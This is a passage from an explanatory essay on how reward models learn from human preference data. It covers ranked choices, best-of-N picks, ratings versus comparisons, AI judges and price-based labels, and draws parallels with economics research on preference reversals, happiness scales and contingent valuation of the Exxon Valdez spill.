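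In 1981, long before anyone ranked chatbot answers, Beggs, Cardell and Hausman used people's rankings of hypothetical cars to estimate demand for electric ones. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, they surveyed households with several cars, whose driving habits were likely to suit an electric one. Even among these households, they found that electric cars would have a low market share, that driving range was the main worry, and that tastes differed significantly between people.

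To test whether people rank all the options with equal care, an analyst can split each ranking into its successive choices and estimate utilities from each choice separately. If the choices differ only in how noisy they are, the utilities estimated from the lower choices should all shrink by the same factor. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, developed tests of the model and allowed for people being less certain about the options they like least. Ben-Akiva and colleagues found in 1992 that lower ranks were less reliable. The usual explanation is that ordering disliked options takes effort and matters little to the people doing it. Unexplained variation can also grow as people work through a long series of pairwise choices.

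In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (2014), Yan and Yoo dispute the usual explanation. They argue that even if people rank coherently, estimates can change from rank to rank because the analyst has chosen the wrong model of the noise. The buses show how this can happen. First choices make the car look better than either bus. But everyone who puts a bus first puts the other bus second, so the second choices make the car look far worse than a bus. An analyst might conclude that the commuters were careless, although they all ranked the options in their true order of preference. Caparrós and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation in 2008. They found that the top choices from a ranking task gave results similar to those of an ordinary choice task, and attributed earlier discrepancies largely to experimental design.

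Estimates that change with rank are good evidence that the simple model is wrong, but weaker evidence that people stopped paying attention. Either way, the lower ranks have a large influence on a reward model trained on every pair. In a ranking of nine answers, 28 of the 36 pairs don't include the winner, and ten include only answers from the bottom five. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, but we can't tell from this overall figure whether they agreed less about the lower ranks.

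### Which pairs to keep

Even if people rank exactly as the Plackett–Luce model describes, splitting their rankings into pairs can bias the estimates. Suppose an unlimited number of people rank A, B and C, which have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, so the true gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1. A Bradley–Terry model would estimate the following gaps, depending on which pairs the analyst keeps.

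| Pairs kept from each response | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair in the ranking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The best against each of the others | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only neighbors in the ranking | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Both of an unordered top two against the third | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Only the best against the worst | 1.19 | 1.81 |

The first two methods are *consistent*, meaning that their estimates approach the true utilities as the data grow. Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved this in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013) for all the pairs in a full ranking and for the pairs whose order is determined by an ordered top-k list. They also proved that using only neighbors is inconsistent unless all the options are equally good. C and A tend to be neighbors when noise has brought them close together, so C beats A in only 81% of the rankings where they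 are neighbors, compared with 88% of all rankings.

An unordered top two causes a different distortion. If someone picks B and C, the response records a win for each over A but no result between B and C. Those two are compared only when one of them comes last. B comes last 24% of the time and C 5%, so C appears to beat B by odds of 4.6 to 1, when the true odds are 2.7 to 1. The resulting win rates fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a check of fit wouldn't reveal the error.

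Khetan and Oh explain that, in general, safe pairs require an item whose exact position is known, with every other item known to be above or below it. An analyst can then pair that item with everything below it, giving those pairs equal weight. In one of their examples, a partial ranking of six items determines the order within 13 pairs, but only six of those pairs are safe. An unordered top-k list has no safe pairs. The analyst can still add up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the response. This is easy for a top two, which has two possible orders, but much harder for a top ten, which has about 3.6 million.

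This analysis assumes that the researcher decides in advance which positions to ask about. If labelers can list as many good answers as they like, the length of the list also depends on their preferences, and the result no longer applies.

Which methods are safe also depends on the form of the noise. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) studies a wider class of random utility models and gives a condition under which using every pair is the only consistent method. Under that condition, pairs from an ordered top-k list would give biased estimates, even though they are safe under Plackett–Luce.

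Real rankings may not follow Plackett–Luce closely enough for these guarantees to hold. When Soufiani, Chen and colleagues applied their methods to 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, estimates based on every pair were further from those of the full Plackett–Luce model than they had been on simulated data. They think this is mainly because the model fits the sushi data poorly.

### Best-of-N data

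Many developers now have a chatbot write N answers to a prompt and have a person or another AI model pick the best, rather than rank them all. They then train only on the pair formed by the winner and one other answer, chosen at random or because it is the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

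They assume a judge who never makes a mistake, and start with a simplified case in which the rejected answer is a fresh one from the same chatbot. Let F(y) be the share of the chatbot's answers that are no better than y. By their earlier result for independent winners and losers, the score of y is the logarithm of how often y wins a best-of-N contest divided by how often the chatbot writes it. If no single answer is common, the gap between two answers y and z is approximately

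(N − 1) · ln(F(y) / F(z)).

With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile of the chatbot's output scores 2.1 higher than one at the 45th. The gap between the 50th and 25th percentiles is also 2.1, but the gap between the 99th and 90th is only 0.3. The scores put the answers in the right order, but the gaps depend on the answers' percentiles, not on how much better one answer is than another. People with utilities of 0, 1 and 10 for three answers would produce the same scores as people with utilities of 0, 9 and 10 for those answers.

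In practice, the rejected answer comes from the same N answers as the winner. With a perfect judge, the better of two answers then wins every comparison between them, so a wider gap between their scores always fits the data better, and there is no best fit unless developers limit the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with such limits, the result approaches the simplified case as N increases.

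Labelers' mistakes can make their choices more informative, because how often they misjudge two answers depends on how far apart the answers are in utility. If their errors follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly, pairing the answer they rate best with a random other one recovers the true utility gaps, for the same reason that pairing it with every other answer does. Pairing it with the answer they rate worst exaggerates the gaps.

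A larger N widens the gaps between scores, so small estimation errors are less likely to reverse the order of two answers. But it also concentrates the data on the best answers and leaves fewer comparisons between middling ones. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8, although larger values did better when there were few comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested this on prompts from UltraFeedback, with another reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the second option needed half as many generated answers. They advise using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are easy to get, for instance when an AI model supplies them.

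That advice depends on counting each pick as one label, however many answers the labeler had to read. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best of N answers takes at most about log₂ N comparisons, or four for 16 answers, but log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one answer. Collecting 2,048 picks this way would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves human effort only if people can spot the best option quickly, which is more plausible for pictures (an example Pukdee and colleagues give) than for long answers.

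They also advise developers to choose which answers the chatbot generates. A reward model for safety mainly has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, so the data should contain many mediocre answers that fall between the two. In their experiment on a safety data set, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. A developer's choice of answers can therefore change the learned gap between a harmful answer and an acceptable one, even if people's opinions of both stay the same.

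## Rating and comparing the same answers: why the results disagree

When a labeler picks the best three of 20 answers, the record doesn't show whether any of the 20 is good. Ratings seem to solve this problem, because a labeler who scores answers one at a time can give all 20 low scores. Rating a large set is also less work than comparing every pair. If both formats measure the same preferences, the answer with the higher rating should also win the comparison.

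Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test of this using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers individually from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their responses. The researchers turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 tied.

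| Share of the 500 pairs | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, mostly because of ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14.2% did they produce opposite winners. Ties are common because the scale is coarse and the workers rated about 80% of answers above 4, which left only three grades for most of the data. Someone who gives two answers a 6 and then prefers one on a closer look hasn't contradicted themselves.

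Ties explain only part of the disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If the ratings and comparisons had been unrelated, the same totals for each response would have produced agreement on about 33% of pairs, not far below the actual 40.6%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the workers, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, and agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, is 63.1%. So one group's ratings matched the other group's comparisons about as well as an extra worker's comparisons did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since combining three workers' responses should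 remove some noise, but we can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary disagreement between people using the human data.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs in both formats, which removes differences between people. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs, but the two formats produced opposite winners on only 8.9%. In another test, annotators saw both answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings, also on a 1 to 7 scale, on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the other answer may therefore matter more than whether annotators give a number or a choice.

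Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two formats. They report in the abstract that people gave denser answers higher ratings but favored accuracy in comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, however, workers preferred an answer for its density in the comparison but marked it down for density in the ratings. These explanations come from a few cases, so they don't establish a general bias in either direction. Neither format favored longer answers. The pairs on which the formats disagreed also tended to have closer ratings, as one would expect if the answers in many of those pairs were nearly equal in quality.

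To see whether the format affects training, the researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's pick 39.2% and the comparison model's pick 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model's picks beat a random answer by 5.0 points and the comparison model's by 4.3. The comparison model's advantage disappeared under ratings, but the 0.7-point difference is well within sampling error for 553 prompts, so there is little evidence that the ratings model was better.

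### When the same people rate and compare

A data set from Nvidia shows much closer agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had each annotator rate two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

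This procedure makes agreement easy. The annotators had just rated both answers, so choosing the lower-rated one would have looked like a mistake. The researchers also kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. These two steps raised a standard measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

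With clean data, the choice of format made little difference to the reward models. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained on comparisons, scored 91.5. Weighting each comparison by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised this to 92.7. The best approach, training first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons, scored 93.7. A further adjustment raised this to 94.1, the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

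Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a more general way to use graded comparisons. They turn each response into a number Z between 0 and 1 and minimize

−Z ln P(A beats B) − (1 − Z) ln P(B beats A).

A tie becomes Z = 0.5, so developers no longer have to discard it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, finer grades made reward models more accurate, and so did including some ties. The method assumes that the average Z for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A, so annotators need to know what the words on the scale mean. Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" as an answer that 75% of people would prefer, while a summary of the 2025 conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 75% implies a score gap of 1.10 and 60% a gap of 0.41, so this choice can change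 the learned gap by a factor of 2.7.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Neither data set shows what happens when the same people answer both questions carefully at different times. Psychologists had done this with bets half a century earlier. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs like this one:

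- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. When they had chosen the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 83% of the time. For 127 students (73%), this happened every time they chose the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, happened only 6% of the time, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

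These choices and prices were imaginary. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after long instructions, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier responses before they gave final ones. The rates in that experiment were 56% and 11%. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the psychologists also report reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

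In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments designed to discredit these findings as applied to economics. The reversals persisted. Grether and Plott even found them stronger with real incentives, although later work has questioned how they measured this. The effect varies with the procedure, and Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996.

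Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, while people who choose have no such starting point. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude that the answers disagree mainly because they depend on how the question is asked, and especially because people overprice long shots. They also conclude that circular preferences cannot adequately explain the pattern. An analyst who assumes that people both choose and set prices by maximizing one utility function will therefore get contradictory estimates.

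These numbers don't apply directly to chatbot ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the chance of winning, and that prices were the exception. Money is an unusual scale for judging bets because the prizes are also in money. But a question about chatbot answers may also draw attention to some features at the expense of others, as Bansal and colleagues suspected with density and accuracy.

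### What a rating assumes

Ratings and comparisons can also conflict because analysts read too much into the numbers. A simple response model for ratings gives each person a set of cut-offs on the utility scale. An answer gets a 4 if its utility lies above the person's cut-off between 3 and 4 and below the one between 4 and 5. An analyst can then make up to four assumptions:

1. A higher number from the same person means a better answer.
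2. Each person's cut-offs stay fixed, so that a 4 means the same on Friday as on Monday.
3. The cut-offs match across people.
4. The steps are equal, so that the difference between 1 and 2 is as large as the difference between 4 and 5.

The last two are much harder to defend than the first. Even the second can fail if someone rates a mediocre answer more generously after reading several terrible ones in a row.

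| Learning method | Higher is better | Fixed cut-offs | Matching cut-offs | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning each person's ratings into pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Estimating separate cut-offs for each person | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Estimating one set of cut-offs for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averaging ratings, or training a model to predict them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

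Averages of ratings depend on the steps of the scale being equal. Suppose two people rate answers X and Y on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | First person | Second person | Average | Average if the top grade is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose two people rate answers X and Y. The first prefers Y, the second prefers X, and Y has the higher average. If the developer relabels the top grade from 5 to 8, X has the higher average, although neither person's preference has changed. Converting the ratings into pairwise comparisons gives each answer one win, so a Bradley–Terry model would give X and Y the same score. Choosing a winner by the original average assumes that the second person's preference for X is weaker than the first person's preference for Y. The winner doesn't always depend on the labels. If X had ratings of 3 and 5, and Y had 2 and 4, X would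 have the higher average under any relabeling that kept the grades in order.

Reward models trained on ratings usually minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The ratings models of Bansal and colleagues and of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues both do this. The best prediction is then the average rating, so the same problem arises. Whether raters use the same cut-offs matters a great deal when different people rate different answers. It matters less when the same people rate every answer, because a uniformly harsh rater lowers all the averages equally.

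### Raters with unknown cut-offs

A common remedy is to subtract each person's average from their ratings and divide by the spread of those ratings. This corrects for some people being harsher or using more of the scale than others, but not for unequal steps between points on the scale. It also requires enough ratings from each person to estimate their average and spread. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) reports that the program chair of a large machine learning conference tried to normalize reviewers' scores in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful."

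Wang and Shah proved that ratings from people with unknown scales can contain useful information beyond each person's ranking, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. In their simplest case, two items are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. Each reviewer would give a better item a higher score but may otherwise use any scale. Because each reviewer gives only one score, there are no rankings, and a method based on order alone can only guess which item is better.

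Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliably better than guessing. Suppose a harsh reviewer would give the better item 2 and the worse one 1, while a generous reviewer would give them 9 and 8. Whoever gets the generous reviewer wins, so this rule is right half the time. But the gap is 8 when the better item wins and only 6 when the worse one does. Wang and Shah's method exploits this difference by choosing the higher-scoring item with probability

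(1 + w) / 2,

where w rises from 0 toward 1 as the gap grows. They prove that it beats guessing whatever scales the reviewers use, and that no rule without an element of chance can guarantee this. The improvement can be tiny, however. With w = gap / (1 + gap), the method is right 50.8% of the time in this example. Wang and Shah also limit their argument to careful work such as peer review, since crowd workers who spend little time on each question may give scores that don't even match their own rankings.

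*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies how many raters it takes to recover a full ranking when everyone agrees on the order and answers without error. Each person has one unknown cut-off and approves every item above it, as with a thumbs-up button. A person's ratings distinguish two items only if the cut-off falls between them. A nearly perfect ranking of n items takes on the order of n² people giving ratings, or n log n pairwise comparisons. For 100 items, that is roughly 10,000 people against 700 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

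Most of the difficulty comes from items that are close together, because few people's cut-offs will fall in the narrow gap between them. If the items were evenly spaced, about n log n people would be enough. In this model, people also need to have different cut-offs. If everyone were equally strict, averages would be easier to interpret, but everyone would divide the items into the same two groups, and adding raters could not improve the ranking.

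### Can researchers average happiness?

Economists have had a similar debate about surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They apply the relabeling of X and Y to whole populations.

Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimate its average and spread from the survey answers. Suppose the first group has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group looks happier. But the survey answers would be the same if each person's true happiness were e^h, where h is their position on the bell curve. The average of e^h is

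exp(average + variance / 2),

which comes to 1.82 for the first group and 2.05 for the second. The second group is now happier because the new scale stretches differences at the top, where that group has more people. Only if the two groups have exactly equal spreads is the order safe from this kind of change.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang checked nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data didn't meet the conditions needed to rank groups without assuming a particular distribution. They also show that some findings depend on the assumed scale, including whether men have become happier relative to women and whether an American program that helped families move to better neighborhoods made them happier. In a 2016 version of the paper, they also question whether different groups use the same cut-offs between answers. There, the data don't fit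 the joint assumption that happiness follows a bell curve and that disabled and non-disabled people use the answers in the same way.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, respond to this sort of skepticism by testing what the numbers predict. They used about 700,000 survey responses from people in Britain, Germany and Australia who had answered year after year. They tested how well people's satisfaction with their housing, relationship, job or health predicted whether they would move, separate, change jobs or go to the hospital, respectively, the following year. In nine of the 12 combinations of country and outcome, one satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status. Many of the differences were small. For moving in Germany, the satisfaction score explained 9.1% of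 the variation and the other variables explained 8.9%. The difference was larger for changing jobs in Britain, at 4.4% against 2.0%.

The relationship was also close to a straight line, so each extra point of satisfaction reduced the chance of leaving by a roughly similar amount. This held when Kaiser and Oswald compared the same people across different years. It is good evidence that higher numbers mean greater satisfaction and that people use the scale fairly consistently.

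It is weaker evidence for equal steps, because that inference assumes the chance of leaving falls in proportion to satisfaction. If a small drop in happiness matters more to a miserable employee than to a contented one, the steps would be unequal even though the line is straight. Comparing people with themselves also can't show that one person's 7 means the same as another's. A company that wants to predict which customers will leave can use the scores without settling any of this, but Bond and Lang's objection still applies to a company that wants to know which of two chatbots makes people happier on average.

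### Scores and comparisons from AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and a model can easily repeat the same task in both formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores and comparisons of one such judge, Llama-3.1-70B, conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. As in the study by Bansal and colleagues, these conflicts include cases where only one format gave a tie.

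Rounding causes some of the disagreement. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and gives another a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. If the developer records only the most likely score, both get a 4, even though their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. The researchers reduced the conflicts to 14.9% by using expected scores on a finer scale and, in the comparisons, combining the probabilities from both orders of presentation.

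Comparisons by AI judges have their own weaknesses. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns judges of generated images and other visuals, reports that the small model Qwen3.5-9B was inconsistent on 54.7% of pairs when the order of the two candidates changed. Scoring candidates separately avoids this problem. *RMGAP* (2026) shows a trade-off between accuracy and stability. The much larger Qwen3-235B ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly when it ranked a whole list of answers, compared with 58.1% when it scored each answer alone. But when the researchers rephrased the prompt, its rankings had a consistency of 16.3%, compared with 40.0% for its separate scores. A reward model trained on preferences did well on both measures, with 70.0% accuracy and 58.0% consistency.

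### Learning from both formats at once

One way to resolve conflicts is to trust one format more. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which trains reward models for robots, edits an AI judge's scores to fit the order given by the same judge's comparisons, on the grounds that comparisons match human judgments better than scores do.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a single set of utilities from both ratings and comparisons. Its model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item, whose utility it also learns. A positive rating counts as a win against the neutral item and a negative rating as a loss, and ratings further from zero indicate clearer results.

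In simulations with a fixed budget, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. Ratings are quick to give and can separate good items from bad ones, but many good items are rated near the top of the scale. The remaining budget can then be spent on comparing those items. This approach seems sensible for a recommender system that shows people only a few items.

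The simulated people used one set of utilities both to rate and to compare answers, and they all had the same neutral point. Real raters differ in strictness, so the model would need a separate neutral point for each person and enough ratings to estimate it. The problem is more serious if people judge accuracy when they rate and style when they compare. The combined score would then mix two preferences in proportions that depend on how much of each kind of data the developer happened to collect.

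## Putting a price on a better answer

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot must weigh better answers to some prompts against worse answers to others. Suppose version A corrects a dangerous medical error, while version B is slightly better written on two other prompts. If labelers only pick the better answer to each prompt, B wins two comparisons and A wins one. Ratings might show that the medical correction matters more, but the steps on a rating scale may be unequal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, suggest asking labelers what they would pay for the better answer. In their version of this example, the correction is worth 100 and each gain in style 0.2, so A is much better overall.

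### Two developers with the same comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the training data show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, no method can always find the version of the chatbot that the developer likes best. Their proof constructs two developers who would choose the same answer in every comparison but want different versions. For example, the first might run a health service and the second a service for writing jokes.

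| Prompt | Version with the better answer | Size of the gain for the first developer | Size of the gain for the second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| First style prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second style prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better version overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

Both developers would record one win for A and two for B. Any method that uses only this record must pick the same version for both of them, so it picks the wrong one for one of them. More comparisons of this kind don't help, because the two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt. This problem applies to RLHF, DPO and any future method that uses the same data.

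The problem arises only if the developer has to trade off answers to some prompts against answers to others. Such trade-offs are hard to avoid, because training has to improve all the answers by adjusting one set of weights, and developers keep the chatbot close to the original model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27 of them ended up higher than at the start, even though the average loss fell. Some of those increases may come from noisy labels, but it would be surprising if none were trade-offs.

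The theorem also assumes that people compare answers without error. If their errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the size of each gap could be inferred from win rates, but win rates are a poor proxy for strength of preference, as the painkiller example showed. Whitfill and Slocum add that most data sets contain only one comparison of each pair anyway.

Comparisons could solve the problem if they covered more than one prompt. A developer could ask a labeler, "Would you rather have the medical correction or both gains in style?" The answer would show which the labeler values more, without attaching a number to either. The usual data contain no comparisons between prompts, and a price is one way to provide them.

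The theorem concerns the preference of one person, the developer. The proof does not rely on disagreement between users, which caused the trouble in the Pell Grant example, so the problem would remain even if everyone had the same preferences.

### Prices from five labelers

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to price the difference between the two answers in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The pairs came from LM Arena and an Anthropic data set, and the results are public as CardinalPrefs. Labelers ranked the two answers and then typed in the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse. They reported that this took about 6–10% longer than ranking alone.

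If w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′ on prompt x, training looks for a reward function r that minimizes the sum over all pairs of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

The gap between two scores should therefore match the price. A gap of 5 on one prompt is worth as much as five gaps of 1 on other prompts, so training can trade a loss on one prompt for gains on others. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the developer's favorite version if the data cover every prompt and answer and the prices are correct.

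To check whether the prices contain more than noise, the researchers trained one model on the prices and another, using ordinary DPO, on the ranking of the answers. They then compared each model's score gaps with prices held out of training. The mean squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on prices. Labelers therefore price answers consistently enough for a model to learn something that the ranking leaves out. This doesn't show that the prices measure importance, because labelers who always offered more for longer answers would also be easy to predict.

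Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution would be. This argument is weaker, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judging a single pair, and doesn't predict how utility gaps vary from pair to pair.

The most direct test of the theorem used pairs of chatbot versions that differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could read all the answers and say which version was better overall. The labelers also compared and priced the answers to each prompt. Training on prices picked the version the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on prices was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because either version counted as right when the labeler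 was indifferent. This is good evidence that prices help with trade-offs, although a labeler who had just priced the answers could have reached an overall judgment by adding up the prices.

One simulation used an existing reward model in place of human labelers. Training on the exact differences between its scores produced an average reward 50% higher than training only on which answer scored higher. Real labelers can't give differences this precise, so the simulation shows the benefit of perfect information about preference strength.

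The results were less impressive when Whitfill and Slocum trained a small chatbot on the human data.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer a higher score | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting each pair by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighting each pair by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
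| The same, for pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. As one would hope, the results were better where more was at stake and worse on style. But guessing would score 50% on the first row, and neither method did much better. The results also varied widely with β, the setting that controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to the original model. With a lower β, the figures in the first row became 50.0% and 65.0%, and with a higher one both were 34.0%.

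### What a dollar has to mean

The method assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler however much she has and whichever answer she gets. Under that assumption, the most she would pay for an improvement should equal the least she would accept to give it up. People rarely behave this way. Rotteveel et al. cite a meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt in which people asked for 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. CardinalPrefs is consistent in always starting from the worse answer, but starting from the better one might have produced very different numbers.

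Linearity is least plausible for the improvements that matter most. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, and none of them could have paid a million dollars to correct a fatal dose in an answer, however important they thought the correction was.

A dollar also has to represent the same value on every prompt. A labeler who programs may offer more for working code than for correct advice about a painkiller she will never take. Her prices would then reflect her own needs, which may differ from the needs of the chatbot's users or the priorities of its developer. Some values in the data set aren't in dollars, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking labelers to rate each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement worth 1.

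Whitfill and Slocum put the labelers on a common scale by dividing each labeler's prices by the spread of those prices. Suppose one labeler offers $1, $2 and $3 for three spelling fixes, and another offers $10, $20 and $30 for three medical corrections. After the division, both have prices of 1, 2 and 3, and the difference between spelling and medicine is lost. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by noting that multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant changes nothing, but that requires the same constant for every labeler, and here each has their own. The division is reasonable if all the labelers see a similar mix of prompts, since it then mainly removes differences in wealth and generosity. *ResponseRank* avoids needing a common unit by using only the order of preference strengths within a group, such as one annotator's responses.

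### The price of an oil spill

Economists have much more experience with questions like these. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit submerged rocks and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Economists can use market prices to estimate the fishing industry's losses, but not the loss to people who would never visit the Sound and still cared about it, because that kind of concern doesn't affect what anyone buys or does. The state of Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, funded a survey to measure that loss.

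*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey in which interviewers visited a national sample of 1,043 people. They spent almost half of a 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. They then asked how the person would vote if the plan cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned at random. The share voting for it was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Afterward, the interviewers asked those who had voted yes about a higher price and everyone else about a lower one.

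Each vote is ordinal, showing only whether someone prefers the plan to keeping, say, $60. The survey could still measure how much people valued the plan in dollars, because money was one of the options and the price varied between people.

The median household would pay about $30. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion, which Carson and colleagues present as a lower bound. The mean is higher because some people would pay far more than $30, but it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The lowest mean consistent with the votes was about $54, or $4.9 billion in total, and a fitted curve that allowed for people who would pay nothing gave a mean of $79, or $7.2 billion. A reward model trained with squared error also estimates means, so a few very high prices can raise its estimates too. Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution,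 on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

Critics, some of them funded by Exxon, argued that such surveys were worthless. The US government's ocean agency, NOAA, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to examine the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a survey could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court if it followed strict rules. Under these rules, researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and ask for a vote on a specific price. They should also describe the plan accurately, remind people what else they could do with the money, let them decline to answer and ask them to explain their votes. When unsure which design to use, researchers should pick the one likely to produce the lower price.

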